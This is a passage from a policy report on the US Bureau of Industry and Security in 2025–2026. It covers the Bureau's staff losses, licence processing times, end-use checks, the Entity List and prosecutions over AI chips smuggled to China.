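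Congress did not cause this loss of staff by cutting the Bureau's regular budget. The Bureau has to replace the people it lost before the new money can enlarge its workforce. The 2027 request implies about 670 existing positions, so with about 430 employees, more than a third of those positions would have been empty in spring 2026. The real gap may have been smaller, because budget documents can count positions that an agency hasn't yet tried to fill. The Bureau aimed to have 100 more people by July 2026, according to Bloomberg's source. In his testimony that month, Kessler gave the number of enforcement positions but not how many were filled.

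### Chips, data centres and machine learning

Licensing chips takes engineering knowledge. A chip's data sheet may list different speeds for different number formats, and an officer has to know which speed counts towards the control threshold. Officers who license chip-making machines need to understand what a machine could produce as well as what the buyer says it will produce.

Inspectors need networking skills to inspect a data centre under the November 2026 rule, which is the subject of the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An inspector who suspects that several customers are really a single customer has to know which network records would show their machines working together.

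Judging a training run takes knowledge of machine learning. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on 30,000 H100 chips for 60 days, using 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. In 16-bit arithmetic each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the run took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below the 10²⁶ threshold in the reporting rule that the Bureau proposed in 2024. In 8-bit arithmetic the same chips are twice as fast, so at 40 per cent the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. An official who counted only chips and days could not tell whether the run exceeded the threshold. They would have to ask about the number format, and know enough to doubt an implausible answer.

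GAO's audit, Kessler's testimony and the Bureau's explanation of its request for technical staff give no count of employees with any of these skills. The closest available figure is 33 technical staff, who decide whether goods in enforcement cases needed a licence. It is not a count of chip engineers, since those goods may be chemicals or biological equipment. The Bureau described the 19 people it wanted to add as "engineers, chemists, biologists". For 2027 it wants 38 specialised engineers, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, but there is no published breakdown by field.

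Job notices show what expertise the Bureau seeks, but not whom it has hired. In February 2026 it advertised for engineers in the licensing office that Albanese used to run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026) requires a year of experience in at least one of several fields, including semiconductors, lasers, AI, machine learning, computer science and electronics. A specialist in either lasers or machine learning could qualify, and the Bureau's records would list either one as a general engineer.

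The entry rules also favour applicants with an engineering degree, which meets the basic requirement. Graduates in computer science or mathematics, common backgrounds in machine learning, need another route. One usually requires a year of professional engineering work under an engineer's supervision, and others involve a licence, an exam or specified coursework. Every applicant must be a US citizen and able to obtain a top-secret clearance. The notice was open for only a week.

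In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a second notice, *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC* (2026), for two positions covering telecommunications, computer networks and security. Only current federal employees and some people who had lost federal jobs could apply. The duties suggest that the positions were in the supply-chain office. The two engineers might know how to inspect a data centre in Malaysia, but such inspections do not appear to be part of the job.

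Former officials told CBS News that as many as 50 skilled people had left over 18 months, including "the key experts on AI" and "our key expert on chips". They may be exaggerating the importance of colleagues they admired. But if the description is fair, the Bureau relied on very few people for its expertise in AI and chips, and one resignation could matter more than a change of several percent in total staff.

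Outside experts fill part of the gap through the Bureau's technical advisory committees, whose members come from industry, universities and government and recommend where to set control thresholds. The committee on emerging technology first met in May 2020, 21 months after the Bureau began recruiting for it, and has since met about four times a year. That may be often enough to advise on a rule, but a licensing officer with a difficult application can't wait three months for the next meeting. Members from industry may also work for companies that the rules affect.

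### Data systems

The Bureau's experts lose some of their time to poor computer systems. The Bureau does not upload its background reports on foreign buyers to the classified database it shares with other departments. Department of Energy officials told GAO that, as a result, they sometimes didn't know a report existed and had no reason to look for it.

While searching old files for precedents, Defense officials also found that the Bureau had removed conditions from licences after a committee of all the departments had agreed on them. They gave GAO seven examples, with buyers in China, India and elsewhere. The Bureau said it had removed conditions from five of these because they repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. The Bureau may have been right each time, but the other departments had spent time writing those conditions and had no easy way to see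 that they were gone.

The Bureau requested $3.5 million for 2025 to begin modernising its systems, enough to fund about 11 positions at average cost. Congress then held the budget at the 2024 level. More money for the Bureau would solve only part of the problem, because the Department of Defense decides on changes to the shared database. Bloomberg's sources say the Bureau's leaders obtained one new tool, software that helps Kessler check applications and lets him block any licence.

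The systems GAO examined handle licence applications and supporting documents. The audit does not describe any database that tracks where chips are after delivery. Compute oversight would need one, and staff to update it and investigate when inspection findings don't match the records.

### Tariffs, cars and other duties

Export Administration's staff also carry out the Section 232 investigations of imports. The best-known investigations in President Trump's first term were of steel and aluminium. In his second term, the Bureau had begun more than a dozen by July 2026, on goods including cars, copper, medicines, timber and semiconductors. The work continues after a tariff takes effect, because companies can ask the Bureau to extend the steel and aluminium tariffs to more products.

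The same division helps to review foreign investment in American companies and decides which military orders factories must fill first. The Bureau has not published how many of its people work on each task, so it is impossible to say how many hours tariff work has taken from licensing. An economist who studies the steel market may never have handled a chip licence. Tariff investigations and licensing compete more directly for staff when they concern semiconductors, because both need people who know the industry. Opening so many investigations was a policy decision, and it added work to a division that was losing staff.

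The connected-car rule competes less directly with chip licensing for staff, because the supply-chain office responsible for it has its own employees, who would not otherwise be reviewing chip licences. Kessler told Congress that the office was "heavily focused" on the rule, whose software ban begins with model year 2027. The office's other projects have slowed for reasons largely unrelated to headcount. During a trade truce with China, the department withdrew a plan to restrict Chinese drones in January 2026 and put a rule on heavy trucks on hold. The office's director, Elizabeth Cannon, resigned that month under pressure from senior officials, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*.

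The supply-chain office could still matter for compute oversight. The Bureau's 2026 request listed data centres among the subjects of the office's future rules, and one of the executive orders the office carries out directed the department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud services. The office's network engineers may be the Bureau's best starting point for a team that could examine who is using a large cluster. Kessler expects the office's workload to stay steady and requested no increase for it in 2027, although about half of its staff had left by the previous spring.

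## Operating data: licences, end-use checks and the Entity List

In 2025 the Bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications, a fifth fewer than in 2023, and the average application took 62 days, up from 38. The Entity List names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply, and the Bureau usually refuses these licences. Additions to the list fell by more than two-thirds. Staff losses may have contributed to these changes, but the Bureau's new leaders also changed how it decides licence applications and which companies it lists.

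| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 37,943 | – | about 30,500 | – |
| Average processing time | 38 days | 60 days | 62 days | – |
| Additions to the Entity List | 465 | – | 142 | 7 by 23 November |

The 2025 figures and the 60-day average for 2024 come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. That report's licensing figures cover calendar years, but the 2023 figures cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2023.

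### What each explanation predicts

A shortage of staff and a change of policy can both lead to fewer licences and longer waits, but they should differ in other ways:

| | Staff shortage | Policy choice |
|---|---|---|
| When delays begin | As applications outgrow the staff, or as experienced people leave | When leaders give new instructions |
| Where files stop | With the officers and analysts who prepare them | With the political appointees who approve them |
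| If applications fall | Waits become shorter | Waits may not change |
| Work that leaders want done | Slow, like everything else | Fast |

Both causes can operate at once. A leader who insists on seeing every file also creates a shortage, of his own time.

### Licences

The Bureau's annual report notes that 62 days is well below the 90-day limit and about the same as in 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. Senator Warren's July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, instead compares the 62 days with 38 days in 2023. She also notes that the Bureau processed 20 per cent fewer applications than its average for 2019 to 2023, an average that works out at about 38,000 a year.

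The average has risen by 24 days since 2023, and 22 of those days were added by the end of 2024, so neither the staff departures of 2025 nor the new administration can have caused that part of the increase. The 60-day figure is hard to check because the Bureau had apparently not published a report for 2024. Warren asked for one in her letter.

The change in 2024 is fairly consistent with a staff shortage. The number of licences processed fell by roughly 25 per cent in 2025, according to two people familiar with the data cited in a Bloomberg article reprinted in Transport Topics. This implies that the Bureau processed about 40,700 in 2024, about 7 per cent more than in 2023, although Export Administration had almost no more positions than a decade earlier. More complicated rules could also have slowed the work, and the totals do not separate their effect from that of a staff shortage.

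A person familiar with the Bureau's operations told Bloomberg that output fell in 2025 because applications dropped by 15 per cent and the shutdown interrupted work. The shutdown lasted 12 per cent of the year. If the Bureau processed nothing during those weeks and did not catch up by December, the two factors would together explain the whole reported decline of about 25 per cent. This probably overstates the shutdown's effect, since the annual report says the shutdown slowed reviews rather than stopped them.

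The average wait stayed at about 60 days even though applications fell by 15 per cent. With the same staff, it should have shortened, except during the weeks of the shutdown. The loss of at least 15 licensing officers could explain why it did not, and so could the instructions that the remaining officers received.

Bloomberg reported that the Bureau's licensing officers were ordered to suspend all processing of applications shortly after President Trump took office. The order lasted for months and was in force in March 2025. Bloomberg relied on one person's account and photographs of an officer's written procedures. If the report is accurate, the suspension was clearly a policy choice, because the officers were at work and could have processed the applications.

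The halt was probably not complete for long. Two months without any processing, added to the shutdown, would have taken up 28 per cent of the year, before counting the drop in applications. Officers must have kept working on some files or cleared much of the backlog afterwards. People familiar with a staff meeting in February 2026 said that Kessler insisted there was no pause and that the Bureau's statistics showed no change in the number of licences issued, and that some of those present groaned. The person familiar with the Bureau's operations called the accounts of the meeting false.

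The average of 62 days also leaves out applications that the Bureau has not yet decided. Warren cites reports that it has held some routine applications indefinitely, despite the 90-day limit. She asked the Bureau how many applications it had received and how many it had processed; the difference would show whether the backlog was growing. In fiscal year 2025 the office that serves exporters answered 35,516 phone calls and emails, 15 per cent more than the year before, and some of these may have been from applicants asking about pending licences.

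The main text of the annual report does not give a separate number or processing time for AI chip licences. The nearest figure comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Intel, AMD and the Dutch machine maker ASML. Members reported that their licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. That average covers older chips as well as the most advanced, and the companies that supplied the data want faster licences. The period also includes the reported suspension.

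The person familiar with the Bureau's operations replied that a shipment of chips to an allied country needs a licence only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If that is right, the 76-day figure comes from unusual cases that deserve more scrutiny than most, and it is a poor guide to how long Nvidia waits for permission to ship AI servers to a new data centre in the Gulf.

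Congress may eventually get better data. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, a 2025 law, requires the Secretary of Commerce to give congressional committees an annual report on licence applications and end-use checks, if there is money to produce it. A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) expected the law to slow the applications it covers, and called the Bureau "chronically understaffed". He also thought closer scrutiny could lead the Bureau to seek more funding.

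### The Under Secretary's review

Since 2025 Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, several people told Bloomberg. His predecessors rarely commented on individual applications, and the regulations give the Under Secretary a defined role only in settling licence appeals. The same people said Secretary Lutnick often demanded the final say as well, which delayed some chip licences.

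At 250 working days a year, 30,500 applications come to 122 a day. Kessler would need about two hours a day to spend one minute on each, and about ten hours to spend five. He presumably looks closely at only a few. A file that an officer has finished may still have to wait until Kessler has had the chance to object, and hiring more officers would not shorten that wait. Companies that complain about delays say Kessler tells them to call him to have a licence approved. If that is accurate, at least some files are ready for a decision and waiting for him.

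The administration denies that this has caused a backlog. The person familiar with the Bureau's operations acknowledged that leaders had taken more control but rejected the account of Lutnick's involvement. A White House spokesman called the new approach "nimble and hands-on" and said the government had stopped approving sensitive exports without proper scrutiny.

The figures for companies on the Entity List give that argument some support. According to the annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for these companies, or about 44 a month over four years. Most were for the Chinese technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. From April to December 2025 the Bureau granted 16, or fewer than two a month, for special situations such as closing down operations in a sanctioned country. Concern about lenient licensing predates this administration. In December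 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that the Bureau was approving most requests to transfer controlled technology to Chinese companies, including companies on the list.

But a stricter policy for blacklisted buyers can explain only a small part of the delays. The Biden administration approved an average of about 525 licences a year for these buyers, while the Bureau processed about 38,000 applications. Exporters of routine goods to ordinary customers were waiting too. Fewer licensing officers and an extra stage of approval most likely combined to cause the 2025 delays, but nobody outside the Bureau can say how many days each cause added without knowing when each file moved from one stage to the next.

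### End-use checks

In fiscal year 2025 the Bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Of these, 54 took place before it decided on a licence and 1,786 after the goods had shipped. Export control officers posted abroad carried out about 88 per cent of all the checks.

If there were 12 such officers, the number given in June 2025, each completed about 135 checks in the year, or roughly one every two working days, including travel and the written report. Each would have covered about six countries if the 73 were divided evenly. With the 25 overseas officials that Kessler reported in July 2026, each would have completed about 65 checks, or one every four working days. The higher figure is probably more accurate for fiscal 2025, which ended more than nine months before he spoke.

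At either pace, an officer has time to visit a warehouse and check serial numbers against a shipping list, but perhaps not to trace the users of a large data centre. If their annual targets stay the same, officers may have a reason to choose the easier visits.

The Bureau made only one pre-licence check for every 565 applications it processed, so it decided nearly all of them without sending anyone to see the buyer for that purpose. A visit after delivery can reveal that chips are missing, but by then the smuggler already has them. A shortage of officers could explain why pre-licence checks are so rare, since each one also delays a licence. The Bureau could equally prefer later checks, because an officer can verify where goods are only once they have arrived.

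The main text of the annual report does not give the number of checks that concerned AI chips or the results of the checks, such as how often an officer could not find the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes end-use checks as a "critical element" of the Bureau's work, but the number of visits alone does not show how effective the checks are.

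US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, diverted some of them to China. The company says that inspections by the Bureau, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of violations, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. Megaspeed has an interest in saying so, but if its account is right, the Bureau had enough staff to inspect the company, and the inspections still did not settle whether it was diverting chips.

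End-use checks are nevertheless better evidence of a staff shortage than licences are, because the Bureau has the legal power to make them and its leaders want more of them. Kessler told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin", while the annual report describes licensing as quick. The administration therefore accepts that enforcement is short of resources, although Kessler said this while it was asking for a larger enforcement budget.

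### The Entity List

The Bureau added 463 parties to the Entity List in 2022 and 465 in 2023. The annual report gives 142 for 2025, but this is probably the Trump administration's net total for its part of the calendar year rather than a total for the fiscal year. The law firm Miller & Chevalier counts 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, and one removal in November, for a net total of 142. The October additions came after the fiscal year had ended, and the firm's count appears to leave out companies that the Biden administration added in January 2025. Comparing 142 with 465 therefore somewhat overstates the decline.

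The Bureau added no one to the Entity List for more than 13 months after 9 October 2025. Warren writes in her letter that there had been no additions since that date and that the Bureau had published only four Federal Register updates in 2026, but she later asks why there had been "only four additions to the Entity List in 2026". She seems to have confused published rules with companies added. Miller & Chevalier found no additions or removals in the first half of 2026, and Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* gives October 2025 as the date of the last additions before late November 2026.

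The gap ended on 23 November, when the Bureau listed Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and denied diverting chips.

The 13-month gap in Entity List additions looks more like a policy choice than the result of a staff shortage. Losing a fifth of the workforce would slow the analysts who gather evidence on each company, but it would not normally reduce the number of listings to zero. The additions also stopped in the same month that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce. Warren cites a Reuters report that the Bureau had held back from listing more than 100 companies that officials had identified as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. If so, analysts had already done at least some of the work needed to list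 them.

The Megaspeed case took a long time even though officials noticed the company early. The Bureau opened its inquiry in 2024 after it saw suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Bureau listed Megaspeed 17 months later.

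On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had for months supported listing Megaspeed, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Asked about the delay, he replied that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). The Bureau listed the company ten days later. By then, Nvidia's links with Megaspeed had become a political scandal, and a Republican senator had proposed a law to force a decision within 30 days.

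That speed suggests the staff could prepare a listing once their leaders wanted one, although they may have drafted it long before. The wait may also have had causes other than reluctance. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation, and a public listing might have warned the people under investigation. A person familiar with the Commerce inquiry denied that Nvidia had intervened, and the White House said that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

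The wording of the listing caused another dispute. The Bureau left out a footnote that it had attached to earlier Chinese listings over advanced chips. The footnote extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods that use American technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that without it the listing would have little effect, because a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's processors. He thought the omission could have been an oversight or deliberate, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The Bureau disagreed. Its spokesman said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. A separate worldwide rule on advanced chips supports the Bureau's position, so the omission is weak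 evidence that an overstretched staff was careless.

### Changes to the rules

Several of the administration's other policy decisions also changed how much work the staff had.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 applied the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. Without it, the Bureau has to find each subsidiary and list it by name, while the parent company can set up another in a few days. Career staff reportedly warned Kessler that the rule would be difficult to implement, although a person familiar with the Bureau's operations disputed this.

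The administration suspended the rule that November in exchange for China suspending restrictions on rare-earth exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the Bureau gave no substantive reason, but the new date matches the end of the extended trade truce. The suspension therefore looks like a diplomatic decision, and it leaves the Bureau's analysts with more companies to find one by one.

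The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have sent the Bureau a large number of additional applications. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions or easier approval for many countries. Two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the new administration announced that it would withdraw it. The annual report calls the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have alienated allies. Warren argues that the lack of a replacement left loopholes through which chips could reach China.

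The formal withdrawal came in November 2026, 18 months after the announcement. Some of that delay could be due to a shortage of people to write rules. Several people told Bloomberg that by spring 2026 the Bureau's International Policy Office, which handled country-specific policy and talks with allies, had no staff left. The Bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the replacement rule. The White House may have turned to them because the Bureau lacked the people, or because it no longer trusted the Bureau's leaders to produce the rule it wanted.

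The case-by-case review of certain chips for China, which began in January 2026, added work while the Bureau was losing licensing officers.

The administration's treatment of the United Arab Emirates instead reduced the Bureau's licensing work. A rule in July 2026 gave the country more favourable status. Warren objected that it allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, to receive advanced chips without a licence despite reported concerns about diversion to China. She also pointed to Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses. The administration says its agreement with the Emirates lets a key military ally invest in American chips under strong security conditions. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule then required licences for chips for the Emirates, except in transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Each exemption means the Bureau has one less application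 to review, but also loses a chance to examine the buyer before the chips leave.

The November rule will probably add more work than any of these changes. Shipments to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as well as Malaysia, now generally need a licence. Under BIS's published text, data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If BIS takes 62 days to decide, the 2025 average, a company would have to apply by 17 December to get an answer in time.

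In this case the Bureau has issued the rule, the White House wants it enforced and the date is fixed. If applications are still pending in late February, a shortage of licensing officers will be a more plausible cause than it was in 2025, unless the files are complete and awaiting Kessler's decision.

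## Enforcement cases: what the Bureau has caught and how

The Bureau's penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 without a larger budget. Two or three cases account for most of the money, and none of them involved smuggled AI chips, so the increase is weak evidence against the claim that the Bureau has too few agents.

### A few cases make up the totals

The Bureau of Industry and Security divides the 2025 total into $108 million in administrative penalties, which it imposes itself, and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, which courts order. In 2024 the two amounts were $10 million and $6 million. Indictments rose much less, from 112 to 162.

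The next table shows how much of each total came from the largest case. The 2026 total is from a law-firm note published by Mondaq, and the other figures are from the Bureau's annual report.

| Type of penalty | Total ($ million) | Largest case ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative, fiscal 2025 | 108.1 | Cadence, 95.3 | 88% |
| Criminal fines, fiscal 2025 | 84.0 | Cadence, 78.5 | 93% |
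| Forfeitures, fiscal 2025 | 81.5 | Helicopter-parts fraud, 70.2 | 86% |
| Administrative, first six and a half months of fiscal 2026 | 258 | Applied Materials, 252 | 98% |

Ten settlements produced the whole administrative total for fiscal 2025. Without Cadence, the other nine add up to $12.8 million, only a little more than the Bureau imposed in 2024. (The Bureau gives the same $108 million for calendar 2025, although four of the ten settlements, worth $4.4 million, date from late 2024.)

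The Bureau's $324 million figure may also count some money twice. Cadence agreed to criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and civil penalties of $95 million, about $213 million in total. But each agency credited part of what the company paid to the other, so the net amount was a little over $140 million, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. If the Bureau's figure includes both penalties in full, it is about $70 million too high.

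Most of the Bureau's criminal cases are much smaller and have nothing to do with chips. Its investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025. Courts sealed two of them, and of the 63 that the Bureau lists, 28 concern guns, gun parts or ammunition. Others concern aircraft parts for Russia, stolen night-vision equipment and unregistered pesticides. None of the 63 concerns AI chips, although one defendant had exported chip-making equipment to China. Chip cases were probably still under investigation then, but the list also shows how many other kinds of cases take up the agents' time.

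### How severely the Bureau punishes

The size of a penalty depends on the value of the goods and on how severe the Bureau decides to be. In November 2024 the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000, about 3 per cent of the value of the goods, for sending $17.1 million of wafers to SJ Semiconductor, which Supply Chain Dive describes as a subsidiary of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Applied Materials shipped about $126 million of equipment to SMIC and paid twice that value, whereas at GlobalFoundries' rate it would have paid about $3.7 million.

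The comparison is rough, because the violations differed and companies that report themselves usually pay less. Exyte, a German engineering company, reported its own violations and paid $1.5 million when the maximum was more than $5 million (Edwards 2026, *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*). Even so, the Bureau can multiply a year's penalties by seeking the maximum from one large company, with no change in the number of agents or violations.

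### Cadence and Applied Materials

Cadence, a California company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. It admitted supplying them to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that the Bureau had put on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons research. Cadence's export control officer told colleagues about the listing on the day it took effect. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under another name, and some hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff.

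The exports began in 2015, and the conspiracy lasted until April 2021. Prosecutors filed charges in July 2025, four years after it ended. The Bureau and the FBI investigated, but the Justice Department's announcement does not disclose how they learned of the sales, only that Cadence did not report them voluntarily. Cadence also did not volunteer some relevant messages or arrange interviews with certain employees in China. More agents in California could have read documents faster but could not have secured those interviews.

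The Applied Materials case was shorter and involved no comparable deception. The company sent ion implanters, machines used in making chips, to South Korea for assembly and then to SMIC without a licence. The Bureau's Boston office and Homeland Security Investigations investigated the case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS for Illegally Exporting* (2026). According to Edwards, the Bureau charged 54 re-exports from South Korea between 23 March 2021 and 3 June 2022. The case was settled in February 2026, almost five years after the first re-export.

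Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations, but the company admitted the conduct in the settlement. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own inquiries without action, according to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce. The Bureau's second-largest penalty therefore came from a civil case against a company that had kept records of its shipments. Smugglers who use false paperwork and shell companies are harder to investigate.

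### Prosecutions over AI chips

The Bureau has helped bring several criminal cases over AI chips since late 2025. The table covers three large ones. The time to charge is a range where prosecutors gave only the year the shipments began.

| Case | Value of goods | Period | Time from first shipment to charge | Investigators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it allegedly diverted in a few weeks | 2024–2025 | 15 to 27 months | BIS, FBI | One guilty plea, one case pending, one fugitive |
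| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | October 2024–May 2025 | About 12 months, to the first guilty pleas | BIS, FBI, Homeland Security Investigations | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Californian server seller | More than $300 million | 2023–2024 | 33 to 45 months, to arrest | BIS, FBI, Defense Criminal Investigative Service | One man charged |

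#### Supermicro

On 19 March 2026, federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors charged Liaw and two others, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker, with conspiring to send servers to China. They did not charge Supermicro itself.

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a company in South-East Asia order the servers and claim to be their final user. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. The Bureau's annual report counts the whole sum as planned illegal exports, but the Justice Department specifically describes as diverted only the servers, worth at least $510 million, that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That amount is more than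 four times Export Enforcement's annual budget.

The case also raises doubts about end-use checks. The manufacturer audited the South-East Asian company in August 2025, and the Department of Commerce later inspected its purchases. Prosecutors allege that both times the conspirators displayed non-working copies of servers that were already in China. The Justice Department has not disclosed whether the Commerce inspector was deceived. Either way, the inspection could not have stopped the spring shipments, which had taken place at least three months earlier.

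The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to three conspiracy counts and to obstructing justice, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Vanguard USA. Liaw, who has not pleaded guilty, and the Taiwan manager, who remains a fugitive, are presumed innocent.

#### Operation Gatekeeper

The Operation Gatekeeper investigation was much quicker. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips that he and others exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China, Trump's DOJ* puts the number of chips at over 7,000, all Nvidia H100s and H200s.

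The Bureau acted while the smuggling was still going on. In February 2025 its investigators seized a shipment in Atlanta with paperwork that misdescribed the goods, and an undercover agent later saw workers disguising chips at a warehouse in New Jersey. Prosecutors have not disclosed whether the Atlanta shipment was the first lead. The United States eventually seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

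Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy, a local news site in Texas. Hsu had paid only $53 million of the $160.8 million price, so he may never have received many of the chips he tried to buy. Agents therefore did not necessarily intercept the other $110 million worth. The two other men charged, who were arrested in late 2025, are presumed innocent unless convicted.

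On the day prosecutors announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China. His announcement did not excuse earlier smuggling, but the H200 was one of the two chips that agents from three agencies had spent months trying to keep out of China.

#### Smaller and more recent cases

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). The alleged shipments passed through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. If the allegations are true, the last of the servers shipped at least 21 months before the arrest.

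In November 2025, prosecutors in a Florida case charged four people over hundreds of Nvidia chips. The alleged operation began in 2023 (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*), about two years or more before the charges. In a separate case, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese citizen in June 2026 to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

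### Detection, speed and the cases nobody sees

These prosecutions show that investigators can uncover large diversion schemes, sometimes within a year, but not what share of schemes go undetected. If agents uncover ten smuggling rings in a year, they may have missed two others or two hundred. More indictments could mean that detection has improved or that smuggling has increased.

If most investigations began with the Bureau's own analysis of shipping data, more analysts would probably find more cases, but if they began with tips from rivals, employees or banks, the number of cases would depend partly on who chose to come forward. The Justice Department did not disclose the first lead in its announcements of the Supermicro and Gatekeeper cases. The Bureau noticed Megaspeed through its own monitoring, but by late November 2026 that inquiry had led to a listing, not to criminal charges.

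The times in the table probably make chip investigations look faster than they are. The controls began in October 2022, so by October 2026 no case could have taken more than four years. Investigations that will take six or eight years are still open and not public. Some will never lead to charges.

Even a fast prosecution may be slow compared with the smuggling. If the spring 2025 shipments in the Supermicro case took three weeks, about $170 million worth of servers left each week. An arrest ten months later might deter other smugglers, but it would not bring the servers back. To stop such shipments, the Bureau has to detain or seize them on the way out. It reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025 but did not say how many involved AI chips.

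The Bureau also depends on other agencies. The FBI took part in all three cases in the table, and two needed a third investigative agency. The Justice Department named five prosecutors in the Supermicro case. If Congress paid for 290 more Bureau agents but no more prosecutors, finished investigations might wait at the Justice Department instead.

### Caseloads

Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials had more cases than their counterparts at similar agencies, but his written testimony gave no figures. The Bureau's 2026 budget request includes a comparison that supports him, citing an average of 23 cases per agent, but the Bureau had a reason to emphasize its workload because it was asking for money.

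Many agents might be managing 30 cases at once, an even higher number, according to Gregory Dunlap, who ran the Bureau's Los Angeles field office until May 2025 and was quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement, Former Senior BIS Agent*. He added that the Bureau does not lead all of them. An agent who supplies export records to an FBI investigation may count it as a case while doing a small part of the work. If agents at the other agencies count only the cases they lead, the gap in workload is smaller than the gap in case counts.

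If the Bureau's roughly 150 investigators have 23 cases each, they have about 3,450 case assignments in total. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau reported 65 convictions, 53 administrative actions and 455 warning letters, or 573 outcomes. At that rate, clearing the existing cases would take about six years, even if each outcome closed a separate case. This estimate is rough, because several agents may share a case and the annual report does not give the number of cases closed without any action. But it is consistent with Dunlap's view that complicated cases take years when each agent has so many.

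Most field offices have 10 to 12 agents covering several states, according to Dunlap. He expected new agents to need months of training or longer before they could run an investigation. Agents have to ask Export Administration in Washington whether a particular product needs a licence, so he thought engineers working directly with enforcement staff would speed up cases. He also wanted more analysts and better data systems.

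Dunlap was less hopeful about a proposal to make chips report their location. He expected many false alarms, each of which the Bureau would have to investigate. If the Bureau lacked the staff to follow up the alerts, a tracking system could add to its backlog.

### The limitation period

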